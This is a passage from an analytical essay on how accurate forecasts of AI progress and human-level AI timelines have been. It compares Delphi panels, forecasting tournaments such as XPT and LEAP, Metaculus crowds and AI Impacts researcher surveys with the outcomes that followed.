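Few of these experiments resemble a forecast of HLMI. Most used students, and many asked almanac questions, such as the diameter of Jupiter, that could be answered by looking them up. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, tested whether the results also hold for forecasts. They gave eight groups of about 20 students and graduates 40 questions about the near future, and later obtained satisfactory answers to 32 of them. Delphi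 worked at least as well as it had on almanac questions. This is useful evidence for short-range forecasts, but the result may not extend to forecasts 30 years ahead.

RAND also published one of the harshest critiques of Delphi, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974). It concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and that better-designed questionnaires should replace it. The later count of 12 to two in Delphi's favor weakens this criticism for short-range questions, but the criticism still seems fair for dates decades ahead.

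### Energy costs

Forecasts of energy costs are easier to score than forecasts of inventions, because experts can give a range for a given year and analysts can later check it against the actual cost. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, checked earlier forecasts for six technologies against actual 2019 costs. They compared the experts' distributions with two kinds of trend extrapolation. One assumes that costs fall at a steady rate over time, and the other assumes that they fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles.

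The trend models did better overall than the experts. This comparison is fairer than the one in Mullins's data because the experts and models forecast the same costs. However, both expected too little progress for almost every technology. When Meng and colleagues looked ahead to 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models', which is worrying given the earlier errors.

Wind experts surveyed in 2015 made the same kind of error. Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021) repeated the survey five years later, in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs by 2050*, and found that costs had fallen much faster than the first group had predicted. The new group expected costs in 2050 to be about half what the first group had forecast.

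The wind power experts were too pessimistic, whereas Gordon and Helmer's panels were too optimistic about fusion and the high-IQ machine. An analyst who wanted to correct today's AI forecasts would therefore have to decide which record is more relevant to AI. Recent AI progress looks more like wind power, since it has been measurable and faster than most forecasters expected. The last obstacles to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) could look more like fusion, if overcoming them requires an invention and no current trend measures progress toward it.

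### Forecasts that nobody can score

The published record leaves out many forecasts. Gordon and Helmer's weapons panel suggested 58 developments, but the final report gives dates for only 32, because most members thought the others infeasible or ineffective. If some of the rejected weapons later appeared, that mistake doesn't count against the panel's dates. Open Philanthropy chose which documents Mullins would score, partly for their analytical rigour. Of the 761 forecasts in them that seemed specific enough to assess, Mullins's team could check only 57%. Those forecasts probably had clearer outcomes than the rest, which may also have made them easier to get right.

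Vague wording affects even the forecasts that analysts score. Gordon and Helmer admit that many of their questions, perhaps most, were ambiguous. Their sketch of 1984 includes light rocket-type weapons for soldiers, but Mullins points out that the bazooka dates from 1942. A scorer could decide that the panel was 42 years too late or that it had something else in mind. The forecast of general immunisation has the same problem, since vaccines against particular diseases existed long before 1964. About 41% of the forecasts in Mullins's study needed at least moderate interpretation.

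The largest gap is in the data on individual experts. Gordon and Helmer's report gives medians and quartiles instead of each member's answers, so nobody can use it to properly test an objection some of their critics raised, that a median favours the majority over the lone forecaster who turns out to be right. Gordon and Helmer accepted part of this criticism and wished they had pressed dissenters harder for their reasons.

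The quartiles allow a rough estimate, for single questions, of how many members beat the median. For the high-IQ machine, about a quarter of the panel gave dates between the median of 1990 and the upper quartile of 2000, all of them closer to the truth than the median. Many of the later dates must have been closer too, but no dates before the median were, so roughly a quarter to a half of the members did better than their group. To judge whether following one of them would have been wise, we would need to know whether the same people also did better on the other questions.

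## Tournaments and panels that score the median and the individuals together

Unlike Gordon and Helmer's report, the records of recent forecasting tournaments include every participant's answers. Organisers can therefore score the participants, their median and a trend line on the same questions, and so test most of the claims about crowds and experts directly.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

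From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in one of these subjects. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and specialists. Later they joined mixed groups, where they could revise their forecasts again. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded people for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

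Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic than the other side, especially about AI in the long run, and that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. The tournament therefore avoided the false unanimity of the Zurich experiment, at least on the long-run threats.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons, so the errors were in different units, such as dollars per kilogram of hydrogen and percentage points on a mathematics test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* therefore gives accuracy in standard deviations, which compare a score with the spread of scores among forecasters. If the scores follow a bell curve, a person one standard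 deviation above the middle is more accurate than about 84% of the participants. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is about the 3rd percentile. Superforecasters and specialists did about equally well, with 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate of these groups.

The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than the average participant by roughly one standard deviation. If individual accuracy followed a bell curve, that would put the median forecast level with a participant at the 84th percentile, so about one participant in six would have been more accurate. But this measures accuracy only relative to the other participants. If they had all been badly wrong by similar amounts, a median that was only slightly less wrong could also have gained a full standard deviation.

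The institute also scored two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either rule. The median seems to have beaten the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak. It did not beat trend extrapolation in this test, which is the most direct so far.

The choice of questions helped the simple rules. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening, and a forecaster predicts 2% while the no-change rule predicts 0%. If the event doesn't happen, the rule's squared error is 0 and the forecaster's is 0.0004. If it does happen, the rule's is 1 and the forecaster's is 0.96. The forecaster's average error is slightly lower, at 0.0196 against 0.02, but the rule scores better 49 times out of 50. On 20 independent questions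 of this kind, there is a 67% chance that none of the events happens and the rule scores better every time.

Showing the forecaster's advantage would take many more questions, or a few disasters. This excuse is weaker for AI benchmarks, which have been changing fast. But the institute's comparison covers all the subjects together, so it doesn't show how a trend line would have done on AI alone.

### Too slow on AI, too fast on climate technology

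Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to the results AI systems later achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The benchmarks are MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
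|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Giving a low probability to something that happens isn't a mistake in itself, but four surprises in the same direction are more worrying, especially if they were independent. In that case, the superforecasters' probabilities imply about one chance in 32,000 of all four outcomes occurring. But similar language models took all these tests, so one unexpected improvement in the models could raise every score. If the outcomes were as strongly correlated as possible, the joint probability would be 2.3%, the lowest of the four. The specialists' probabilities imply one chance in 500 if the outcomes were independent and 8.6% with the strongest possible correlation.

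An earlier contest produced similar results. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by Steinhardt that tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and the actual scores on benchmarks such as MATH fell far into the upper tail of their forecast distributions. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

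On climate technology, the XPT participants made the opposite error and overestimated progress. Superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram, and the specialists' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air, the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes a year and the specialists' was 0.60 million, while the actual figure was 0.01 million.

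In both subjects, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters. This put them closer to the truth on AI and further from it on hydrogen and carbon capture. Someone who had seen only the AI results might have decided to trust specialists on all technology, and would then have done worse on climate. Averaging the two groups' medians would have been less accurate than using the better group's alone, because both medians were on the same side of the truth each time.

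The median can miss badly on one subject and still win the tournament because the overall score averages many questions. Suppose that on 34 questions people's errors scatter in both directions, so that individuals are off by 10 points on average and their median by 5. On another four questions, all on one subject, everyone is too low by about 30 points, and so is the median. Over all 38 questions, individuals are off by 12.1 points on average and the median by 7.6. The median's average error is 37% smaller, but that improvement is irrelevant to a reader who cares only about the subject of those four questions, where taking the median gained nothing.

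More XPT questions will resolve in 2030. In one of them, participants forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Tournaments like the XPT record what people think at one time. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in 2025, surveys the same panel every month and repeats some questions to see how opinions change. The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes a panel of over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. Some of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, and the others qualified through open tournaments held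 by the company Good Judgment. Members of the public also answer the questions.

The experts are a broader group than the AI researchers AI Impacts surveys. Of the 277 experts who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* survey (2025), 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were research staff at policy think tanks. "The median expert" on this panel is therefore the middle of a mixed group, fewer than a quarter of whom were computer scientists.

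In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. The question defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it could cost at most five times as much as the human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median forecasts give a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier, 50% of 2050 or earlier and 75% of 2065 or earlier.

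The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, a condition headlines can easily omit. An expert who gave the median answer to every question would put a 40% chance on AGI by 2050 (an 80% chance that it arrives this century, times a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 if so) and 60% by 2065. Their overall median year would be around 2057. The panel's actual unconditional median could differ, since this calculation multiplies medians.

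Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a slightly earlier date, 2047. LEAP twice asked both groups how historically important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rank 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Over nine months, the average answer rose by 0.39 to 7.89 among superforecasters and by 0.20 to 8.06 among experts.

### Forecasting what the panel will say

Some LEAP questions have no outside answer, so panellists forecast the panel's later opinions instead. For one of these, they predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each of three scenarios, at the end of 2030, as the best match for reality. The scenarios described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Even in the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and some household robots can make a cup of coffee.

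The Forecasting Research Institute first reported its panel's average answers as probabilities, with a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think the candidate is 90% likely to win. Similarly, a panellist who thinks rapid progress is 10% likely could still expect 23% of a divided panel to choose it.

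One of the LEAP report's authors replied that asking about other panellists' judgements is an established method, and that it lets the institute reward accuracy on questions with no clear-cut answer. That is a good reason to ask, but the answers still aren't probabilities. In December 2025 the institute changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

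This objection doesn't apply to the AGI question, which asks for the probability that a majority of the panel will agree that a system meets the definition, and the year in which it will. The answers are proper probabilities of a vote, so if a system meets the definition in 2045 but most panellists accept this only in 2048, the correct answer is 2048. The delay could be substantial, because people disagree even about the present. According to the reply, some people thought that the slow scenario for 2030 had already come true by 2025, while the critic described that scenario as nearly AGI or AGI outright.

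### LEAP's near-term medians so far

Most of LEAP's questions can be checked against outside results, and some of those results are already known. The table compares the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 with later results on four measures. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests difficult programming. The time horizon, measured by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, is how long a human expert needs for software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time.

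| Measure | Forecast for end of 2026 | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mostly below 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | 14% (median expert) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours (median expert), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

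The largest miss is on FrontierMath. Todd, a panel member, forecast 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most forecasts, but AI systems had already reached 40% by the end of 2025.

The median expert expected LiveCodeBench Pro scores to rise from 14% in 2026 to 33% by the end of 2030. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing in December 2025. Todd puts the best score by the end of that year at 53%. Only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected 60% or more for 2030. However, a commenter on the institute's article points out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is worth nearly seven percentage points, so the 14% forecast for 2026 amounted to about two problems.

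METR's figure is the closest of the four. The best horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was most of the way to the experts' forecast, with more than seven months left in the year. In October, Todd thought his own year-end forecast of six hours was on track. If he is right, the experts' median will be a little over half the true value.

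The panel's longer forecast for the same benchmark is harder to understand. The experts' forecast for 2026 implies growth from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December, a doubling about every seven months. At that rate, AI would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, but the median expert gave 2030 and the median superforecaster gave 2028. The median forecaster may be a different person on each question, and some may have expected progress to slow. But if that rate continues, the experts' median date will be more than two years too late, and a trend line will have been more accurate.

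Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, so the panel didn't underestimate everything about AI. Early scoring also exaggerates how one-sided the errors are. The best score on a benchmark can only rise, so results in July can show that a year-end forecast was too low, but nobody can tell that it was too high until December. The three forecasts in the table that AI has already overtaken aren't independent either, since better models raise both benchmark scores and revenue.

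### A crowd that expected faster progress

Another survey shows that a crowd's median can be much closer on AI benchmarks. AI Digest recruited 421 people, mostly through social media and its AI newsletter, to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. The table shows how their medians did, as scored in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Where OpenAI's o3 model raised a score while the survey was open, the table gives the later starting value.

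| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
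| Americans naming technology as the top US problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median was closer than a no-change forecast on the first six measures. The no-change forecast was closer only on public concern, which hardly changed. This fits the institute's explanation for the XPT results, that no-change forecasts do well on slow-moving questions, and suggests that they are easy to beat on AI benchmarks.

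A trend line would have been harder to beat, but it would have underestimated revenue. Many respondents who gave reasons extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, and the survey had given them an outdated figure for OpenAI. Tripling the true starting point, about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, gives $19.2 billion, which is far below the outcome because revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

Individuals could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the answer, so people were fairly well calibrated, but for revenue only 58% did.

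The forecasts for FrontierMath show how one piece of news can move a crowd's median. Shortly after the benchmark came out, OpenAI announced that o3 had raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high after it. The combined forecast of 40% was nearly perfect because the two groups happened to err in opposite directions. If everyone had answered before the announcement, the same crowd would have been much less accurate.

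People who expected HLMI by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmarks than people who expected it later, though the difference was small enough to be chance. So there is little sign that this crowd did well because it expected HLMI soon. The AI Futures Project writes that the crowd's good benchmark forecasts would "naively" indicate that AI is on track for HLMI in 2030, but they do little to support that date, because people with later dates predicted the benchmarks just as well.

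### Metaculus on AI

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has combined its users' predictions on many AI questions. Analysts have disagreed about whether its crowd expects too much progress or too little. In 2021, *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* found weak evidence that users had expected more progress than occurred. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) studied 69 questions that Open Philanthropy had commissioned for a tournament with prize money.

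Prieto looked at where each true value fell in the predicted distribution. If a crowd has no bias, true values should fall in the lower half about as often as the upper half, and across all 69 questions they did. But the crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out overall, much as errors about AI and climate technology could in the XPT. Prieto doubts that all of these measures are relevant to AI, since many of the supercomputers in the computing questions mainly run scientific simulations.

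Forecasts were no more accurate on questions with more forecasters. Each question had 25 to 100 forecasters, and in groups that large, adding people whose errors are correlated improves accuracy very little.

Prieto concludes that Metaculus narrowly beat chance, meaning a forecast that spreads the probability evenly over the range of possible answers. The crowd's forecast did better than that on about 70% of questions. A commenter who works for Metaculus points out that this is a harsher test than it sounds. The best possible forecast of the sum of two dice beats an even spread over 2 to 12 only two times in three, because unlikely sums sometimes come up. The average score is more worrying. On a scale where the even spread scores zero, the tournament forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus's questions about quantities or dates.

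Metaculus defended its record in an analysis of all its resolved AI questions. On yes-or-no questions, its forecasts had a Brier score of 0.207. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Perfect foresight scores 0 and always saying 50% scores 0.25, so Metaculus did better than a coin flip, but not by much. Someone who is always 71% confident in one answer, and is right 71% of the time, would score about the same as Metaculus.

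Metaculus's forecasts of quantities and dates did better. It measured these with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole predicted curve with one that jumps from 0% to 100% at the true answer. The average score was 0.096, where lower is better. Metaculus argues that luck is even less likely to explain this result. It also warns that knowing about the drivers of AI progress, such as access to hardware, may not be enough to forecast when AGI will arrive.

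These comparisons are all with chance, which is much easier to beat than a good individual or a trend line. The crowd can also be far too optimistic about a benchmark. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), the median of 15 forecasters was at one point 65.7%, and the middle half of the combined forecast ran from 52% to 78%. The outcome was about 41%. Most LEAP forecasters later predicted too low a score on the same benchmark. Since forecasts have missed in both directions, an analyst can't correct them simply by assuming that crowds always expect too little.

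Metaculus's newest evaluation tests AI forecasting programs, or bots, against people on all subjects, not just AI. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points. In theory, enlarging a group steadily improves its average forecast only if the new members are about as good as the existing ones, and here the much larger pool of bots did far worse than the small one.

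## Surveys of AI researchers, scored against what happened

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, mostly with the same questions, so it has an unusually long record of their forecasts. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hasn't arrived, but the surveys also ask about dozens of nearer milestones, and AI has reached many of them.

### Four rounds

For the 2016 round, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) answered. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the second round as a rerun with almost identical questions and the same two conferences. The response rate was 17%, and only about 6% of respondents had also answered in 2016.

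In 2023 the organisers invited researchers who had published in any of six venues instead of two, which Grace and colleagues say had no notable effect on opinion. The organisers used the same six venues for the fourth round in December 2024, which AI Impacts describes in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio reports that they sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 answers, a response rate of 10%. After they removed people invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained.

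The table shows the year in which each round's pooled distribution reached 50% for HLMI and for full automation of labour (FAOL).

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
| Gap between them | 77 years | 104 years | 69 years | 56 years |

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023.

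### Two ways to ask about the same thing

The gap between the two dates is hard to explain as a real difference between tasks and occupations. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia gave machines an even chance of doing every task within 30 years. But those asked about occupations thought automating the job of AI researcher would take 109 years. The figures for North Americans were 74 and 124 years. A machine that can do every task can do an AI researcher's tasks, so one date in each pair must be wrong.

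Grace and colleagues mention two more possible causes, based on testing the questions. Respondents may picture physical work when they think of an occupation but not when they think of a task. They may also take FAOL to mean that employers have adopted the machines, although the question tells them to consider only feasibility. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that some respondents imagine a world in which AI is better at everything but people still hold a few jobs, such as priest. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, doubts that respondents have thought this through, since it would mean leaving AI that does everything better mostly unused for several generations.

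The other wording effect depends on whether people are asked for years or probabilities. In 2023, people asked to name years put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while people asked to give probabilities put it 34 years away. The effect also appears for nearer events. In 2016, people asked when an image-sorting milestone would have even odds said 2020, four years away, while people asked for its probability by 2026, ten years away, said 50%. Grace and colleagues noted in 2017 that earlier forecasting research had also found such differences but gave no clear guidance on which form is more accurate.

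More respondents wouldn't help. To see why, treat each answer as a single date, and let the first wording shift everyone's answer by w₁ years and the second by w₂. With T as the true date, b as the shared error and eᵢ as personal noise, a person who gets the first wording answers T + b + w₁ + eᵢ. If half the sample gets each wording, the average of a very large sample approaches

T + b + (w₁ + w₂)/2,

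and the difference between the two halves approaches w₁ − w₂. A large survey therefore measures the difference between the wordings very well, but it can't measure either shift separately. The truth might be near the earlier answer, near the later one, or outside the range between them.

Suppose individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 years and the two wordings differ by 17 years. With n people per wording, the standard error of the measured difference is 30 × √(2/n), which is 4.2 years for 100 people and 1.3 years for 1,000. The larger survey estimates the 17-year difference more precisely but does not reduce it.

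### Grading the milestones

The 2016 survey asked its panel when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander compared the panel's median answers with what had happened. AI had won at top-level poker in 2019 and written a passable high school history essay in 2023, both in the years the panel expected. By his count, six other milestones had come sooner than the median date, and six had come later or were overdue. The only result outside the panel's 90% range was for the video game Angry Birds, at which AI still had not beaten the best human players.

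This looks like a crowd with little shared error, but the count depends on debatable judgements. A strict reading of the dates in Alexander's table gives eight milestones that came late or were overdue, some by a year or less. He also counts two milestones, transcribing speech and building a 3D model from a video, as reached when grading the 2016 panel but as unreached when grading the 2022 panel. Without those two, four of the 2016 panel's milestones came early and eight were late, so the panel expected slightly too much progress.

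The 2022 panel did far worse. The table shows the nine milestones that Alexander counts as reached when he grades that panel.

| Milestone | Reached | 2016 median | 2022 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at top-level poker | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | 2021 | 2020–21 | 2025 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 2022 | 2021 | 2027 |
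| Answer simple factual questions | 2022 | 2021 | 2026–27 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2022 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |

All nine milestones came sooner than the 2022 panel expected, and the panel had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of arriving by the time they did. AI had already reached the first three before the survey began, and respondents may have assumed that they had misunderstood questions about things that already existed. That would not explain the panel's error on the five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed. The panel had expected those to take between four and ten years.

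For the three milestones that AI had already reached, all the errors were in one direction, because nobody could name a date that was too early. Averaging the answers therefore could not reduce the average error, and everyone who gave an earlier date than the median was closer to the truth. A few respondents answered zero. The second claim about crowds, that they beat most of their members, was false for these questions.

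The panel was also bad at predicting the order of milestones. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon the 2022 panel expected milestones and how soon they came. The panel expected AI to master Angry Birds first, but it still hadn't.

By the autumn of 2023, respondents had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4, but their dates for the 32 repeated milestones moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 moved later. They expected AI to write simple Python code in 2025. 80,000 Hours thinks it could definitely do so by 2024, and perhaps in 2023, so the panel's forecast was still too late, though by much less than before.

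The largest misses are in mathematics. The 2023 round's pooled distribution gave even odds that AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by about 2050. By December 2024, the median had moved later, to about 2054, even though AI was improving. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, which would be about 28 years earlier than the later forecast. Some other experts had expected a solution sooner. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2025 round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the most optimistic quarter gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve such a problem by 2040, while the most sceptical quarter gave 30% or less.

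Todd also reports that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October 2026. Some of those results would surely be good enough for a top mathematics journal, another of the milestones. The 2016 panel had expected AI to reach it in 2066, and the 2022 panel in 2037.

That changes the assessment of the 2016 panel. Its near-term forecasts could be checked first, and they happened to be well balanced between early and late. When Alexander graded the panel in 2023, its forecast of 2066, one of its most distant, did not yet count as either. That forecast has now turned out to be 40 years too late.

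### Habit, haste and missing information

One explanation for these errors is Platt's law, Charles Platt's observation that forecasters put human-level AI about 30 years away whatever the current year is. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, note that predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so". Alexander suggests that people choose such dates for how they sound, since thirty years is soon enough to interest an audience but too far off for anyone to ask which current research will lead there.

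A habit like this could make one panel look much more accurate than another that answered in the same way. If people always say that a moderately hard milestone is six years away, a 2016 panel will predict 2022 and a 2022 panel will predict 2028. If AI reaches the milestone in 2023, the first panel will be off by one year and the second by five.

Alexander tested this by comparing the milestone dates from 2016 and 2022. Under Platt's law, the dates would have moved six years later. The median shift was three years, halfway between that and no change. His table shows that 27 of the 32 dates moved later, seven of them by six years or more.

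Habit was only part of the explanation, however. Eight milestones moved by exactly one year because the median answer changed from ten years ahead in 2016 to five years ahead in 2022. Those respondents thought AI was getting closer, but they expressed this by moving from one round number to another. In 2022, the median was exactly five or ten years ahead for 22 of the 32 milestones. The panel predicted that folding laundry would take five years, the same as winning at poker, which AI had already done in 2019. Answers this coarse can't rank many milestones, which probably contributed to the low correlation.

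Platt's law fits the HLMI dates badly. The 50% year barely moved between 2016 and 2022, and across the four rounds its distance from the survey fell from 45 years to 38, 24 and 18. Earlier surveys didn't all give the usual 30 years either. Müller and Bostrom report that at a 2006 conference on the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 41% of respondents thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would.

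Alexander's other explanation is that respondents hadn't thought much about the questions. Many of them had spent their careers on something like computer vision or robot arms, and they may have made up a date on the spot. Surveys on other subjects show that small changes in wording can shift opinions formed this way. The 2016 questionnaire took 12 minutes, and a commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the 2023 results, points out that very few respondents had thought at length about AI's long-term impacts.

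Haste would explain the wording effects and the round numbers. By itself, it should make some people's forecasts too early and others' too late, but it produces a shared error if hurried people fall back on the same default. "About five years" is a reasonable default for something difficult that doesn't exist yet, but it is always too late for something that already exists.

Missing information must also have played a part. Almost nobody who answered in the summer of 2022 had seen ChatGPT, and a thousand more respondents who hadn't seen it would have been just as surprised. Missing information can't explain the mistake about poker, because that result had been public for three years. Researchers also don't seem to have simply copied one another's HLMI dates. In 2023, only 10% of those asked thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about HLMI, although their forecasts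 were very far apart, so many of them probably didn't know what their colleagues expected.

### What moving medians reveal

Some shared error is detectable even before HLMI arrives. If a crowd's median date is m₁ in one year and m₂ in a later year, and the true date is T, then

|m₁ − T| + |m₂ − T| ≥ |m₁ − m₂|.

When two medians for the same event differ, at least one must be wrong by at least half the gap. The AI Impacts median for HLMI moved from 2060 in the 2022 round to 2042 in the December 2024 round, so one of those dates is at least nine years off. According to 80,000 Hours, the Metaculus median for AGI moved further, from about 50 years away in 2020 to 2033 in February 2026, so one of those dates is at least 18 years off. Both crowds were large enough to average out most of their noise, so the forecasters in each must have shared most of the error.

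Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier. Ajeya Cotra, who built a detailed model of the computing power needed for human-level AI, gave a median of 2052 in 2020 and revised it to 2040 in 2022. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record, gave earlier dates in 2023 than in 2022. A change in membership could explain one crowd's shift, but it is unlikely to explain all of these shifts.

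But crowds can share an error without reasoning badly. If important evidence arrives in 2022, even a crowd that reasoned perfectly in 2020 should change its forecast, and so should every other crowd. The joint movement therefore doesn't show whether the earlier crowds lacked the same information or made the same mistake.

The details suggest some of both. One of Metaculus's AGI questions started at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. The date then rose by about 15 years, for what Alexander calls approximately no reason, and fell again in April 2022, when Google published its PaLM language model. He quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who thinks people often change their dates after a big announcement because it prompts them to reconsider the question, even if they learn little from the announcement itself. One of Cotra's several reasons for her change was that she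 had lowered her bar for what would count.

The two groups also changed their forecasts at different times. Metaculus forecasters had already moved their date earlier in spring 2022, but the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey that summer still gave 2060. The researchers' date moved earlier only in 2023, whereas ChatGPT and GPT-4 had little effect on the Metaculus date. So some evidence for an earlier date was already public when the researchers answered in 2022, and other forecasters were using it.

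The next revision may not move the date earlier again. In the year to February 2026, the Metaculus median moved later by two years.

### The case for using the medians anyway

Alexander criticizes the surveys harshly but still thinks they are better than nothing. A correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 is weak but positive. Metaculus has done better. Its forecasts beat Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates an event's probability from how often it has happened before, by 0.88 points on 56 yes-or-no questions about AI and by 1.25 points across all 1,373 questions.

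Alexander also warns against correcting the forecasts by instinct. Someone who hears that the experts are unreliable can decide that AI will come much later than they say, because experts fall for hype, or much sooner, because experts are slow to notice change. In 2023 he advised planning for a wait of 10 to 40 years, with a wide margin on either side, before AI can do anything humans can do. That was sensible, but a range from 2033 to 2063 is too wide to settle most of a government's decisions.

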